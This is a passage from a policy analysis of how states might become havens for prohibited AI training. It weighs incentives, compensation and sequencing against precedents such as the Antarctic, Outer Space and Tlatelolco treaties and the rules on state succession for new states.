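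The result has limits. Haven status hardly changes over time, so the economists could only compare countries and could not test whether a country becomes a haven as its government improves. They also classed each country as either a haven or not. On a graded measure of financial secrecy, large economies score as partial havens too, and the link with good government is harder to find. The economists left Liberia out of their main calculations because it fit the pattern so poorly.

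Countries with open shipping registries scored 0.38, about half the tax havens' average. That fits the explanation, since a shipowner leaves no property in the country and has less to fear from its government. A company that builds a 100-megawatt data centre leaves billions of dollars' worth of chips in the host country. If the pattern holds, AI havens should be at least as well governed as tax havens. They will also need far more electricity. The Cayman Islands' grid peaks at little more than the 100 megawatts that one such data centre would use. Iceland, with fewer than half a million people, generates about two gigawatts on average, and Bhutan's state investment fund has mined bitcoin with the country's hydropower. Small states like Iceland and Bhutan, along with the richer Gulf states, look like better candidates than most of the poorest countries.

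Rented or portable chips weaken that prediction. A developer that needs a cluster for two months has to trust the government only for that long. Kazakhstan's short Bitcoin boom suggests that cheap electricity can attract movable machines even where the grid and government policy are unreliable. In addition, Dharmapala and Hines studied countries that had chosen to be havens, but a government too weak to inspect its own data centres could host prohibited work without choosing to. Bad government would make a country more likely to become that kind of haven.

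### When a state gains by joining

Suppose a treaty offers a state payments worth B and access to chips, AI services or markets worth A, and that penalties worth D await it if it stays outside. Outside, the state has a probability p of attracting prohibited development that would earn it Y. Leaving aside any danger from the AI itself, it gains by joining if

B + A + D > pY.

Y should count only what the state would earn from prohibited work beyond what it could earn by using the same electricity lawfully. A country with one spare power station could sell its output to an ordinary data centre, so prohibited work would have to pay more.

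Suppose ten data centres would pay a state $5 billion in taxes, rent and fees over their lifetimes. That is $500 million each, or 5 per cent of the Carnegie model's estimate of roughly $10 billion for the value of a 100-megawatt site. If the state has a one-in-twenty chance of attracting them, its expected loss from joining the agreement is $250 million. Once they are running, joining would cost it the full $5 billion.

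Early agreement can still cost the other parties as much as late agreement. Nobody knows in advance which state will attract the business, so they have to win over every candidate. If there are twenty candidates, each with a one-in-twenty chance, paying each $250 million costs $5 billion, the same as buying out the one that succeeded. If every government thinks its chance is one in ten, each will want twice as much, and early agreement will cost twice as much as late agreement.

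Early agreement is cheaper for other reasons. An established haven can demand more than the income it would lose, because it knows how badly the parties want the work to stop. By then, the power company, landowners and perhaps the finance ministry depend on the business and will resist closing it. The haven may also have let a developer finish a dangerous model, which no payment can undo. Before the business arrives, the parties can offer help that costs them less than it is worth to the recipient. For example, once they have a useful and lawful AI model, letting twenty countries use it costs little more in development than letting one use it. They can also offer money, as the 1987 Montreal Protocol on ozone does through a fund that pays developing countries' compliance costs.

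Differences in borrowing costs also make a bargain possible. Suppose the expected $250 million would arrive in ten years. It is worth about $80 million today to a government that borrows at 12 per cent, and about $170 million to one that borrows at 4 per cent. A rich country could pay $100 million now, and both countries would be better off than if it paid the full $250 million in ten years.

Signing an agreement can also make a state less likely to attract prohibited AI development, because a developer would be less willing to send chips to a state that had promised to refuse them. Konrad and Stolper's *Coordination and the Fight Against Tax Havens* treats the survival of a tax haven as a coordination problem between the haven and its investors. Resisting foreign pressure is expensive, so a haven does it only if it has enough revenue, and its revenue depends on how many investors choose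 it. Some havens therefore earn a great deal while similar countries earn nothing. But AI depends less on having many investors than banking does, and one rich customer might be enough to make a haven worth defending.

### Why closing havens one at a time costs more

A state's incentives change when other states join an agreement. *Fighting Multiple Tax Havens* (Elsayyad and Konrad, 2010) studies a high-tax country that offers to pay two tax havens to close. The havens compete for foreign savings by lowering their fees. Some savers use only one particular haven, while others go wherever the fee is lowest.

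Their formulas can be applied to a country with 100 units of savings and a tax of 30 per cent, where 60 units always stay at home, 10 are loyal to each of two havens, and 20 go to the cheaper haven. With both havens open, each can expect to earn 3 units. That is what it could earn by charging its loyal savers the full 30 per cent, and competition for the other savers wipes out any further gain. If one haven closes, the other has no competitor and can charge the full 30 per cent on 30 units of savings, so it earns 9.

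| | First haven | Second haven | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both close together | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| One closes after the other | 3 | 9 | 12 |

Closing both havens would bring the country twelve units of extra tax, but closing them in sequence would require the same amount in compensation, leaving no net revenue. In the model, the country always benefits from making the havens a joint offer and never from closing them in sequence. Closing only one haven leaves the country worse off than closing neither, because its savers pay higher fees.

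The joint offer works because the country pays only if both havens accept, so neither can hope to become the last one open. Each might still refuse if it expected the other to refuse, so Elsayyad and Konrad suggest a small payment to a haven that accepts alone. If the country has to approach the havens one at a time, it should start with the one with the most loyal customers. Elsayyad and Konrad observe that the campaign by the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, did roughly the opposite, since most of its early agreements were with smaller havens.

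The same effect would apply to promises made before any AI haven exists. Suppose nineteen of the twenty candidates sign. If the business is still looking for a host and the twentieth state is suitable, that state's chance of being chosen rises from one in twenty to close to certain, and its expected income rises from $250 million towards $5 billion. An offer that was generous when the state was one of twenty candidates would now be far too small. Treaty-makers would therefore do better to have the states sign together, or to make each state's commitment depend on the others', and to begin with the candidates that already have chips and power.

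The last remaining haven is a bigger problem for AI than for taxation. If nine of ten equal tax havens close, a government may at least recover some revenue, but a single remaining AI haven with enough chips can complete a prohibited training run. The model also leaves out new entrants. When the last haven becomes very profitable, other countries have a reason to become havens too. That would reduce the last haven's income, but it would also give the parties to the agreement more states to persuade.

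### What developing countries could object

A state may consider an offer unfair even if it covers the state's expected loss. The UN General Assembly declared development a human right in 1986, with only the United States voting against. Today's rich countries built their industries before anyone restricted them. A government with few other prospects might reasonably ask why it should give up a new industry to reduce a danger that other countries' companies created.

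Access to compute is already very unequal. Lehdonvirta and colleagues divide the world into a Compute North, which has chips suited to training AI models, a Compute South, whose chips are better suited to running them, and a Compute Desert, which has no public cloud chips for AI. In their census of October 2023, the Netherlands was the only country outside the United States that offered the newest Nvidia chips in its cloud regions. South Africa was the only African country that offered any AI chips, and those dated from 2017. Hosting data centres would give countries with little compute a say in how companies use AI. A ban on the largest clusters would limit the influence they could gain.

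New and developing states also have reason to distrust rules written by the countries already ahead in AI. Some saw AI safety as a repeat of the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and American opponents of a treaty can sound as if they agree. In *The Trouble With AI Safety Treaties*, McBride and Thierer (2025) argue that AI safety depends on continued American leadership and that binding limits would let rivals catch up. They add that governments break such treaties when their security or prosperity is at stake. If that is true of the great powers, a poor country that keeps its promise gives up income and gets no safety in return. Even a treaty that everyone obeyed could preserve the present order by letting a few countries keep the powerful models they trained before the ban.

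A state may be willing to comply with a treaty but lack the officials to do so. Under the seabed ruling, Nauru has the same duty of diligence as Germany. An AI treaty could require each party to pass a law, register chips, train inspectors and report every year, which would be hard for a ministry with a dozen staff. A plain prohibition would be easier to administer than a licensing system, though, and a country with no large data centre has little to inspect.

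How strong these objections are depends heavily on the threshold. A ban at 10²¹ FLOP, which one H100 reaches in a month, could stop a university in Nairobi from training a modest model for local languages. A ban at 10²⁵ would affect hardly any developing country's own researchers for now, and the country would mainly lose the chance to host foreign developers. The objection about development is therefore serious at the lower threshold but fairly weak at the higher one. The complaint about existing advantages applies at both thresholds, and only real limits on the leading countries and a share in the benefits of lawful AI would answer it.

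### Whether competition between countries corrects bad rules

Some writers think countries should compete over AI rules and that havens are useful. The Human Progress article argues that regulation protects established companies and that governments, like restaurants, serve people better when they have competitors. It recommends Singapore, Estonia, the United Arab Emirates and El Salvador as "flags of convenience" for AI start-ups, mainly for their low taxes and simple rules. It says development would continue elsewhere if the United States introduced heavy licensing.

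A good argument for letting countries decline to follow a shared rule is that the rule may be mistaken, since governments know little about the risks of systems that nobody has built. If every country adopts the same bad rule, there is no comparison to show what a better one would have done. A worldwide ban at the wrong threshold could block useful medical or scientific work for years, and the officials who run it would have little reason to admit the error.

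Competition between countries corrects a bad rule only if the people who choose it also live with the results. A country that licenses unsafe restaurants makes its own residents ill, so it has a reason to stop. But suppose a state with one-thousandth of the world's population earns $5 billion by hosting a training run whose expected damage, spread evenly over the world, is $1 trillion. The state's share of the damage is $1 billion, so it gains $4 billion while everyone else loses $999 billion. Competition would reward the state for hosting the run, even though the decision is terrible for the world as a whole.

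In *Offshore*, Nussbaum (2023) expects AI to follow offshore finance, with companies splitting their work among countries to escape each one's rules. He expects small states to gain from looser rules, as they have from registering ships. He doubts that governments will control this well, given their poor record against money laundering. His example is a firm that uses an unprotected model to produce election propaganda for a neighbouring country. This needs much less compute than a frontier training run, so it is harder to stop.

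The case for letting countries compete over rules is therefore strongest for rules on privacy, liability and ordinary products, which mostly affect the country that makes them or customers it can protect at its border. The case is weakest for development that could cause great damage in countries that never agreed to it. A treaty limited to such development would leave governments free to compete over everything else. Its members would still need a way to find mistakes in the treaty, such as regular reviews of the threshold or supervised exceptions for research, because no country outside it would be trying different rules for them to compare with their own.

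## Treaties that banned an activity before states practised it

States have occasionally given up an activity before any of them practised it, and some of those promises have lasted for decades. Governments have seldom tried to regulate a weapon before its use in battle, and the main examples outside warfare concern Antarctica and space. Most of these treaties banned something no state was doing. The Treaty of Tlatelolco, which keeps nuclear weapons out of Latin America, is different because five countries already had such weapons when it opened for signature in 1967. It bound states that had not yet done what others were doing, as a treaty on AI relocation would bind possible host countries.

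In 1980, David Collingridge described an inherent problem with early rules, which an essay on autonomous weapons from the International Committee of the Red Cross, ICRC (2019), recounts. While a technology is young, governments can control it but know too little about its harms to justify doing so. By the time they know enough, control has become difficult.

### Antarctica

Twelve states signed the Antarctic Treaty in December 1959, banning military bases, manoeuvres, weapons tests and nuclear explosions on the continent. Navies had already been to Antarctica, so only the nuclear part of the ban was purely pre-emptive. The treaty also froze the territorial claims of seven signatories without ruling on whether they were valid. The British, Argentine and Chilean claims overlapped, and in 1952 Argentine sailors had fired over the heads of a British landing party. The United States and the Soviet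 Union were best placed to put forces in Antarctica, but each gained more from keeping the other out than it could expect from having a base there. Any party with voting rights may send observers into any station at any time without asking permission, and governments have used this right since the 1960s.

The Antarctic Treaty did not cover mining. Oil companies began asking about licences around 1970, and in 1988, after six years of talks, the treaty's voting members finished a convention that would have allowed mines under strict conditions. No company had found a deposit worth working in Antarctica, and nobody knew which country's claim might contain one. In 1989 Australia and France refused to join the convention, which could not take effect without the countries that claimed territory there, including these two. Two oil spills early that year had helped turn opinion against it, one from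 an Argentine supply ship off the Antarctic Peninsula and the much larger *Exxon Valdez* spill in Alaska. In October 1991 members of the treaty signed the Madrid Protocol, which prohibits all mineral activity except scientific research.

The Madrid Protocol's ban on mining in Antarctica took effect in 1998, and nobody has mined there since. Russian ships have surveyed sediments that may hold oil. Critics regard the surveys as prospecting, while Russia calls them science. The voting members can lift the ban at any time if they all agree. From 2048 any of them can call a review conference with a lower threshold for change, but the ban stays until a binding set of rules for mining replaces it. A state can also withdraw if the parties adopt a change that fails to take effect within three years. Negotiators who worry about making a mistaken AI rule permanent could copy this design, because it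 lets the parties reconsider the ban but keeps it in force if they can't agree.

Antarctica was easy to protect because it had no government that could invite miners in and no residents who would have profited. Even so, countries outside the Antarctic system objected to it. From 1983, Malaysia attacked it at the United Nations as a club of rich countries, but joined it in 2011.

### Nuclear weapons in orbit and on the seabed

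The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 bans nuclear and other weapons of mass destruction from orbit and from the Moon. Both superpowers could have put a bomb in orbit by then. The United States had exploded a nuclear bomb 400 kilometres above the Pacific in 1962, damaging several satellites. But a bomb in low orbit passes over its target only at certain times and is hard to maintain, while a missile in a silo is cheaper, more accurate and always ready. The treaty does not ban such missiles, even though their warheads pass through space on the way to the target.

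Nobody inspects satellites before launch under the treaty. The parties rely on their own radar and telescopes, which can track an object but can't easily reveal what is inside it. The Soviet Union soon tested a missile that put its warhead into a low orbit and brought it down before it had circled the Earth once. American officials decided this was not a breach, because the warhead did not complete an orbit and the tests carried no nuclear charge. The Soviet Union kept the system until the early 1980s. In 2024 the United States said that Russia was developing a nuclear weapon to destroy satellites from orbit. Russia denied it, but vetoed a Security Council resolution that reaffirmed the ban.

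The Seabed Arms Control Treaty of 1971 is the least demanding of these agreements. It bans states from fixing nuclear weapons, or launchers for them, to the ocean floor more than twelve nautical miles from the coast. Planners had considered the idea, but nobody had built such a weapon. The United States and the Soviet Union were the most likely to build one, but both already had submarines, which the treaty does not restrict. Submarines can carry the same missiles and are harder to find because they move. A party may observe another's activities on the seabed and ask for an explanation. If doubts remain, it can propose an inspection or go to the Security Council. France never joined the treaty. There is no public evidence that any state has broken the ban.

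### The Treaty of Tlatelolco

In October 1962 the Soviet Union's missiles in Cuba brought the superpowers close to war and showed that a state could host nuclear weapons it was unable to make. Latin American governments began to negotiate a nuclear-free zone soon afterwards and opened the treaty for signature in February 1967. No country in the region had a nuclear weapon of its own. Argentina and Brazil had the strongest nuclear programmes and the most to gain from keeping the option to build one, partly because each feared the other.

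The *Treaty for the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons in Latin America (Tlatelolco Treaty)*, published by the IAEA, the UN's nuclear inspectorate, requires each party to "prohibit and prevent" the manufacture, testing, storage or deployment of nuclear weapons in its territory, including on behalf of anyone else. The control system must check, among other things, that nobody uses weapons or nuclear material from abroad for these activities on a party's soil. Each party must start negotiating an inspection agreement with the IAEA within 180 days of ratifying, and must report twice a year that nothing prohibited has happened. Under the original text, a party that suspected another of a violation could demand a special inspection, normally at its own expense. The parties kept the right to use nuclear energy for peaceful purposes.

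Article 28 set an unusual rule for entry into force. Every state in the region had to ratify the treaty, outside powers had to ratify its two protocols, and the inspection agreements had to be in place. These conditions would take decades to meet. One protocol covered foreign powers with territories in the region. In the other, the nuclear powers promised to respect the zone and not to use or threaten nuclear weapons against its members. But any state could waive the conditions for itself and accept the treaty at once, and Mexico and El Salvador had done so by April 1968. The Federation of American Scientists' *Treaty for the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons in Latin America* dates the treaty's entry into force to 25 April 1969, when eleven countries had ratified it and waived the conditions.

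The states that mattered most took much longer. Brazil ratified in January 1968 but did not waive the conditions until May 1994, so it was not a full party for 26 years. Argentina signed in 1967 and ratified in January 1994. Chile, which had ratified in 1974, gave its waiver on the same day as Argentina. Meanwhile, Argentina secretly built a uranium enrichment plant, which it announced in 1983, and Brazil's armed forces ran a nuclear programme outside international inspection. Both governments also claimed that the treaty let them explode nuclear devices for peaceful purposes.

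The two countries changed their minds mainly because their politics changed. Elected governments replaced the military regimes in the 1980s, the countries began visiting each other's nuclear sites, and in 1991 they set up a joint inspection agency. They then asked for amendments, and in 1992 the parties gave the IAEA alone the power to make special inspections, which eased fears about industrial secrets. Cuba signed in 1995 and ratified in 2002. Mexico's foreign ministry, the Secretaría de Relaciones Exteriores (2013), confirms that all 33 states of the region have ratified the treaty and waived the conditions.

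The treaty did not stop Argentina and Brazil from approaching a nuclear weapon. Once they had decided against one, however, they could join an agreement that their neighbours had already tested for 25 years.

The treaty's original terms also kept out some willing states by barring territories in dispute between a Latin American country and a power from outside the continent. Guyana and Belize, both former British colonies with larger neighbours that claimed their land, could not join when they became independent. An amendment of May 1991, which the Dutch treaty gazette Tractatenblad reproduces, opened membership to independent states in the zone that had joined the United Nations by December 1985. A treaty against AI havens could easily repeat this mistake, since governments often refuse to join agreements that include a state whose borders or existence they dispute.

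### Blinding lasers

Sweden first proposed a ban on lasers that blind soldiers in 1973, according to Laser Focus World's *Vienna meeting sets ban on blinding laser weapons*. Doswald-Beck (1996) recounts in *New Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons* that when Sweden and Switzerland tried again at a Red Cross conference in 1986, most governments thought the weapons were science fiction. Opponents of a ban had argued that a soldier was better off blind than dead. The International Committee of the Red Cross, where Doswald-Beck was a lawyer, then held four meetings of experts on whether such lasers would work, what they would do to the eye and how blindness compared with other war wounds.

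By 1995 blinding lasers were close to production. A Chinese company, Norinco, offered a portable laser at an arms fair that spring, with a leaflet advertising that it could injure enemy soldiers' eyes. The US Army was about to buy a laser mounted on an M16 rifle that could blind people up to a kilometre away. Doswald-Beck thinks these products helped the campaign, because ministries that had expected such weapons to be years away were no longer indifferent. *Blinding Laser Weapons Must Be Banned Now* (Ratnasabapathy, 1995) listed eight countries with research under way, including the United States, Russia and China.

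At the last preparatory meeting, in January 1995, the United States was the only country to oppose a new protocol outright. Human Rights Watch published a report on American laser programmes in May, and in July 51 members of Congress wrote to the Secretary of Defense in favour of a ban. The Secretary reversed the policy on 1 September. The conference opened three weeks later and adopted the protocol on 13 October.

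The ban on blinding lasers covers only those specifically designed to cause permanent blindness to the naked eye or to an eye with ordinary glasses, according to the ICRC's summary. Armies kept their lasers for measuring distance and guiding bombs, even though these can blind people by accident. Britain and France had insisted on protecting such uses. The protocol does not provide for inspectors.

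Armies had less to lose from a ban on blinding lasers than the technology suggested, because an army that introduced the weapon could expect to face it soon afterwards. Human Rights Watch's *Precedent for Preemption*, a memorandum written to win support for a ban on autonomous weapons, cites the ICRC's estimate that a blinding laser would cost no more than an ordinary rifle. Experts at the 1991 meeting expected rich countries to keep their lead for 20 to 30 years at most.

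Since the protocol on blinding lasers took effect in July 1998, there has been no confirmed case of a party using a purpose-built blinding laser in war. The ICRC's announcement, in the Acronym Institute's *Blinding Lasers Ban Enters Into Force* (1998), calls it the first ban on a weapon before its deployment since 1868. That claim may be slightly overstated. Ratnasabapathy reported the ICRC's account of an American soldier blinded by a flash from an Iraqi bunker in the 1991 Gulf War, although nobody established that the source was a purpose-built weapon.

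The same conference had met mainly to tighten the rules on landmines, but it did not complete that task, according to SIPRI, a Swedish institute that studies arms control. The governments banned a weapon that no army had adopted, but could not agree on tighter rules for one that many armies had used for decades. The two cases differed in more than timing, since generals also thought mines were more useful.

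### Balloons and the Moon

The first Hague Peace Conference, in 1899, considered a permanent ban on dropping explosives from balloons. Balloons of the time drifted with the wind and could not hit a chosen target. *Emerging Technologies and LOAC Signaling* (Jensen, 2015) describes how the delegates were unsure what the technology would become and settled for a five-year ban on attacks from "balloons or other similar new methods". France, Germany, Italy and Russia ratified the ban, but Britain did not. Its generals hoped that better weapons would make up for a small army.

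When the ban came up for renewal in 1907, the sides had changed. France, Germany and Italy had made progress with aircraft and opposed renewal, while Britain had begun to fear for its naval supremacy and supported it. The conference extended the ban until the end of the next peace conference, but France, Germany, Japan and Russia did not join. An Italian airman dropped bombs on Ottoman positions in Libya in 1911, and the main powers in the First World War all bombed enemy cities. The declaration had no inspectors and did not apply in a war that involved a non-party. Watts (2015) points out in *Regulation-Tolerant Weapons, Regulation-Resistant Weapons and the Law of War* that the declaration is technically still in force because the war prevented the next conference.

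The ban on small explosive bullets in the St Petersburg Declaration of 1868 lasted better, but it had a similar gap. Britain insisted that the ban apply only in wars between signatories, which left it free to use the bullets in its colonies against people who had taken no part in the negotiations.

The Moon Agreement of 1979 failed because the important states never joined. It declares the Moon's natural resources the common heritage of mankind and obliges its parties to set up international rules for mining once mining is about to become feasible. In 1979 nobody could mine the Moon. Only the United States and the Soviet Union had brought back samples, and neither joined the agreement. American space enthusiasts and companies campaigned against it because they expected it to force them to share profits or technology. It took effect in 1984 because it needed only five ratifications, which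 came from Austria, Chile, the Netherlands, the Philippines and Uruguay. Saudi Arabia joined later but withdrew in 2024, leaving 17 parties.

Many states have taken a more permissive approach. In 2015, the United States passed a law that lets its citizens own what they extract in space. Luxembourg, which has no rockets, passed a similar law in 2017 to attract space-mining companies, much as it had attracted investment funds. More than fifty countries have since signed the American-led Artemis Accords, which treat extraction as compatible with the Outer Space Treaty.

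### Which explanations fit

Watts names six traits of a weapon that affect whether states will accept a rule on it: how effective it is, how new it is, how widely it is deployed, how treatable its wounds are, how much it disrupts the military or social order, and how bad its public reputation is. States have rarely given up an effective weapon, especially one that can win a war by itself or reach targets nothing else could. Watts finds disruptiveness an especially strong sign that a weapon will be hard to regulate, because established powers have often used law to try to protect their military advantage from new weapons, and few if any of these attempts worked. A weapon's newness can make it easier or harder to regulate. Landmines show that a patient campaign can make even a common weapon notorious enough to restrict.

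Watts derives the traits from the same history they are meant to explain, so the fact that they fit it proves little. He also concedes that politics, timing and personalities may matter more. But the traits fit balloons and lasers well. Aircraft let armies reach cities far behind the front, while blinding lasers added little to what a rifle could already do.

The wider set of cases allows a rough test of five explanations. The entries describe the position when each treaty opened.

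| Activity | Expected value | Likely winners | Checks | Great powers | Lawful substitute | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mining in Antarctica | Low | Unknown | Strong | Joined | Mines elsewhere | Held |
| Nuclear weapons in orbit | Low | Superpowers | Weak | Joined | Missiles | Held |
| Nuclear weapons on the seabed | Low | Superpowers | Moderate | Most joined | Submarines | Held |
| Nuclear weapons in Latin America | High for a few | Argentina, Brazil | Strong | Joined by 1979 | Nuclear energy | Held, with long gaps in membership |
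| Blinding lasers | Modest | A few, briefly | None | Joined | Other lasers | Held |
| Bombing from the air | Low in 1899, high by 1907 | Unknown, then clearer | None | Split | None as good | Failed |
| Mining on the Moon | Low at first, perhaps high later | Superpowers | Weak | Stayed out | None on the Moon | Few joined |

Nearly every successful treaty of this kind banned an activity that states expected to gain little from, but the Moon Agreement shows that low expected value isn't enough. Lunar mining was worth nothing in 1979, yet the superpowers refused to join because the agreement required them to promise a share of future profits. Antarctica's ban required no sharing and favoured no party. A pre-emptive treaty seems easier to accept when every party gives up the same thing.

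Uncertainty about who would win helps explain why states changed sides between 1899 and 1907, but it can't explain the Outer Space Treaty, since everyone knew which two countries could put bombs in orbit. Each of those two feared the other's bombs more than it valued its own, and that fear can also lead states to accept a ban.

Detecting violations matters less than one might expect. The laser protocol has held without inspections, and the ban on bombs in orbit has held with very weak ones. The parties could tolerate doubt about compliance because cheating on either agreement would have brought little advantage. Where the banned weapons were worth having, as in Argentina and Brazil, agreement required inspections.

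Great-power agreement and a lawful substitute both fit the cases well. Every ban that held had the support of the leading powers, though often because they had already decided the activity was not worth much. Substitutes help explain that decision. The superpowers gave up bombs in orbit and on the seabed while keeping missiles and submarines that did the job better. In 1907, by contrast, no other weapon could do what aircraft promised to do. The table can't show how much each cause contributed, because it covers only seven cases and the causes are so closely linked.

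### Whether these conditions hold for AI

A worldwide ban on the most powerful AI models would resemble the air-war declaration of 1907 more than the Antarctic protocol, because the models' expected value is high and the leading firms are already at work, concentrated in two rival countries. Advanced AI is also effective, disruptive and already in wide use, and by Watts's criteria each of these traits makes resistance more likely. The Hoover Institution adds that military AI is hard to regulate by law because of vague definitions, civilian uses, rivalry between states and the difficulty of verification. A ban would be easier in two respects, since developers would keep a large lawful business in models below the threshold, and big clusters of chips are easier to find than a rifle-sized laser. But because a secret violation could be very valuable, an AI treaty would need stricter checks than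 those of the Outer Space Treaty.

Jensen argues against early bans in general, on the grounds that most warnings about new weapons proved unfounded and that the existing law of war can guide states as they develop new weapons. Aerial bombing is an awkward example for him, since bombers killed hundreds of thousands of civilians before states agreed on detailed rules in 1977. His argument also depends on the law of war already covering every weapon, and no comparable law limits the training of AI models.

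Failed rules can still be useful, because later negotiators and courts build on them. The ban on explosive bullets helped delegates in 1899 to outlaw bullets that expand in the body, and in 1963 a Japanese court relied on unratified air-war rules from 1923 when it judged the atomic bombings. This benefit matters for laws that armies will need for centuries, but it offers little protection against a haven for prohibited AI development, where a single training run may take two months.

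Most countries would lose less from a ban than the leading firms or their governments. A possible host with no large cluster would give up only a small chance of future income, like each of the twenty candidates in the earlier example. The expected value is low, nobody knows which host will win, and ordinary data centres are a lawful substitute. Pre-emptive bans have held under similar conditions, although AI as a whole does not meet them.

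Renic, in *New Blog post*, argues that the best opportunity to control autonomous weapons comes when people expect a usable version soon. The laser campaign supports his argument, since Chinese and American products made the danger believable while hardly any army had a stake in the weapons. Countries that might host AI development reach that moment at different times, so the Emirates may be past it while Bhutan may not have reached it. If negotiators waited until every potential host saw the danger, a treaty would come too late for the countries that build fastest.

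Tlatelolco is the best precedent for binding such states, but the countries that accepted it first were mostly those least able to build a bomb. Argentina and Brazil stayed out for a quarter of a century, and Cuba, the only member known to have hosted foreign nuclear weapons, ratified last. An AI treaty could likewise collect dozens of signatures from countries that lack the electricity for a large data centre.

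The waiver would also work less well for AI. When Mexico renounced nuclear weapons, its neighbours had slightly less reason to want them, so each new member made it easier for the next to join. With AI, each country that refuses to host prohibited development leaves more of the business to the remaining countries, which gives them more reason to stay out. Article 28 as first drafted would protect early members from this, because nobody was bound until everybody was, but a single state could block the treaty forever by refusing to join. A compromise would be to let the treaty take effect only when a named group of states with chips and electricity had joined, and to let all other states use the waiver.

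All five nuclear powers eventually promised not to attack Tlatelolco's members with nuclear weapons, and the members were safer if their neighbours also stayed within the treaty. A country that refuses to host an AI developer, by contrast, would be safer only if the work stopped everywhere, including in the countries that have most of the chips. Latin American states promised to forgo nuclear weapons while the nuclear powers kept theirs, much as other states did under the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Countries asked to forgo AI hosting would have less reason to accept such an arrangement, because their restraint would do little for their safety while the leading powers continued the work.

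## New states, special zones and places under no state

A treaty binds the states that join it, but new states can form afterwards. South Sudan, the newest member of the United Nations, separated in July 2011 from Sudan, which had belonged to the Non-Proliferation Treaty since the 1970s. Fourteen years later, South Sudan had not joined the treaty. This gap has done no harm because nobody expects South Sudan to build a bomb. A new state with spare electricity could do more damage to an agreement on AI. One possible example is Greenland, which has fewer than 60,000 people, plenty of meltwater for hydropower and, since 2009, a right under Danish law to choose independence.

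Most of the places where a treaty might be hard to apply already exist. Only three countries have become independent and joined the UN since 2000, but the world has more than 5,000 special economic zones, and companies have begun to put AI chips in orbit.

### What a new state inherits

In state succession, one state replaces another in responsibility for a territory's foreign relations. The Vienna Convention on Succession of States in respect of Treaties (1978) has opposite rules for the old state's treaties, depending on how the new state emerged. Under Article 16, a former colony need not keep a treaty merely because the colonial power had applied it there, though it may join most multilateral treaties by sending a notice, without asking the other parties. Under Article 34, a state that separates from another, or emerges when another dissolves, keeps the treaties that covered its territory.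 A treaty ceases to apply only if the states concerned agree, or if applying it to the new state would defeat the treaty's purpose or radically change how it works.

The clean slate protects self-determination, since a colony had no say in the treaties its rulers made. Dumberry (2015) reports in *State Succession to Bilateral Treaties* that the drafters extended this reasoning in their 1972 draft, which gave seceding states a clean slate too. The 1974 version kept it only for secessions that closely resembled decolonisation. Developing countries thought this exception would encourage separatists, so the final conference removed it.

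It is unclear which rule would apply to Greenland. Denmark ruled it as a colony until 1953 and then made it part of the kingdom, so lawyers could argue for either article. Denmark has also never joined the convention. The Dutch government's treaty database entry, *Vienna Convention on succession of States in respect of treaties*, lists only 23 parties, most recently Brazil in 2019. Eleven of them emerged from the break-up of Yugoslavia, Czechoslovakia or the Soviet Union. A new state cannot join the convention before it exists, which the French lawyer Brigitte Stern called the convention's "hidden defect". Article 34 would therefore bind Greenland from its first day only if the rule had become customary international law. Dumberry thinks it has not, because earlier practice on secession mostly supported a clean slate.

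Treaties on boundaries and other territorial arrangements are more likely to survive when a new state forms. *Succession to Bilateral Treaties by Seceding States* (Keith, 1967) notes that even lawyers who believed new states start with a clean slate made an exception for "localized" treaties. Articles 11 and 12 of the convention preserve borders and the rights and restrictions attached to a piece of land. The International Court of Justice treated Article 12 as customary law in 1997, when it ruled that Slovakia was bound by a treaty on Danube dams that Czechoslovakia had made with Hungary. Restrictions on military use can survive too. Russia agreed in 1856 not to fortify the Åland Islands in the Baltic, and in 1920 a commission of jurists advised the League of Nations that Finland, by then independent of Russia, had to respect the agreement.

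Drafters of an AI treaty might try to attach their ban to the land in the same way. This could work for a named site, such as a hydroelectric dam and the industrial park beside it. It probably wouldn't work for a general ban on training, which, like most arms-control treaties, limits what people may do anywhere in a country.

### Reviewing inherited treaties one by one

Many new states have preferred to examine each inherited treaty separately. Julius Nyerere, who led Tanganyika to independence in 1961, held that colonial-era agreements could not bind a country that had not been free to refuse them. His government offered to apply Britain's bilateral treaties for two years if the other side did the same. After that, any treaty the two sides had not renewed would lapse, unless customary law kept it in force.

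The International Law Commission, the United Nations body that drafted the 1978 convention, collected the declarations that followed. Uganda gave itself about fifteen months to review its inherited treaties, and Burundi took four years and then two more. Zambia instead presumed that each treaty was still in force until its lawyers found otherwise. The Commission concluded that such a declaration is only an offer, which each treaty partner may accept expressly or by continuing to apply the treaty.

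Zambia's version would be much safer for an AI treaty. Under Tanganyika's, a government that did nothing would be free of the treaty after two years, about as long as a data centre takes to build.

Naming future states as members in a treaty doesn't solve the problem, because under the Commission's draft Article 10 such a clause takes effect only if the new state accepts it in writing. The tin agreement of 1960 provided that newly independent territories would become members automatically, but Congo and Nigeria signed and ratified it as other states did. The coffee agreement of 1962 gave new states 90 days to opt in. Barbados declined, while Kenya let the deadline pass and joined three years after independence.

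Asking the future government to approve an agreement in advance worked better. In 1966 Britain and Venezuela made an agreement about the disputed border of British Guiana, and the colony's assembly approved it. Guyana became independent a few weeks later, and both Guyana and Venezuela treated Guyana as a party to the agreement. Denmark could likewise ask Greenland's parliament to approve an AI treaty now, which would make it politically harder for an independent Greenland to disown the treaty.

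### How three new states gave up nuclear weapons

The most ambitious attempt to bind new states from the start followed the end of the Soviet Union in December 1991. Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine had more than 3,000 Soviet long-range nuclear warheads on their soil, though Moscow kept the launch codes. The Soviet Union had belonged to the Non-Proliferation Treaty as one of five recognised nuclear powers, so a state that inherited its place through ordinary succession might have claimed a right to keep the warheads. An AI treaty that let a few licensed states do what it forbade to others would have the same problem if one of those states broke up.

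Under the Lisbon Protocol of 23 May 1992, Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine took on Soviet arms-control duties without the Soviet Union's right to keep nuclear weapons. Article I, reproduced in Atomic Archive's *Lisbon Protocol (1992)*, bound them and Russia to the Soviet obligations in START, the 1991 treaty that cut American and Soviet long-range nuclear weapons. Article V, in the text published by the Federation of American Scientists, required the three to join the Non-Proliferation Treaty as states without nuclear weapons "in the shortest possible time". The estimates and dates below come from the Arms Control Association's *The Lisbon Protocol At a Glance*.

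| | Long-range warheads, 1991 | Joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty | Last long-range weapon left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belarus | 100 | July 1993 | November 1996 |
| Kazakhstan | 1,410 | February 1994 | April 1995 |
| Ukraine | 1,900 | December 1994 | June 1996 |

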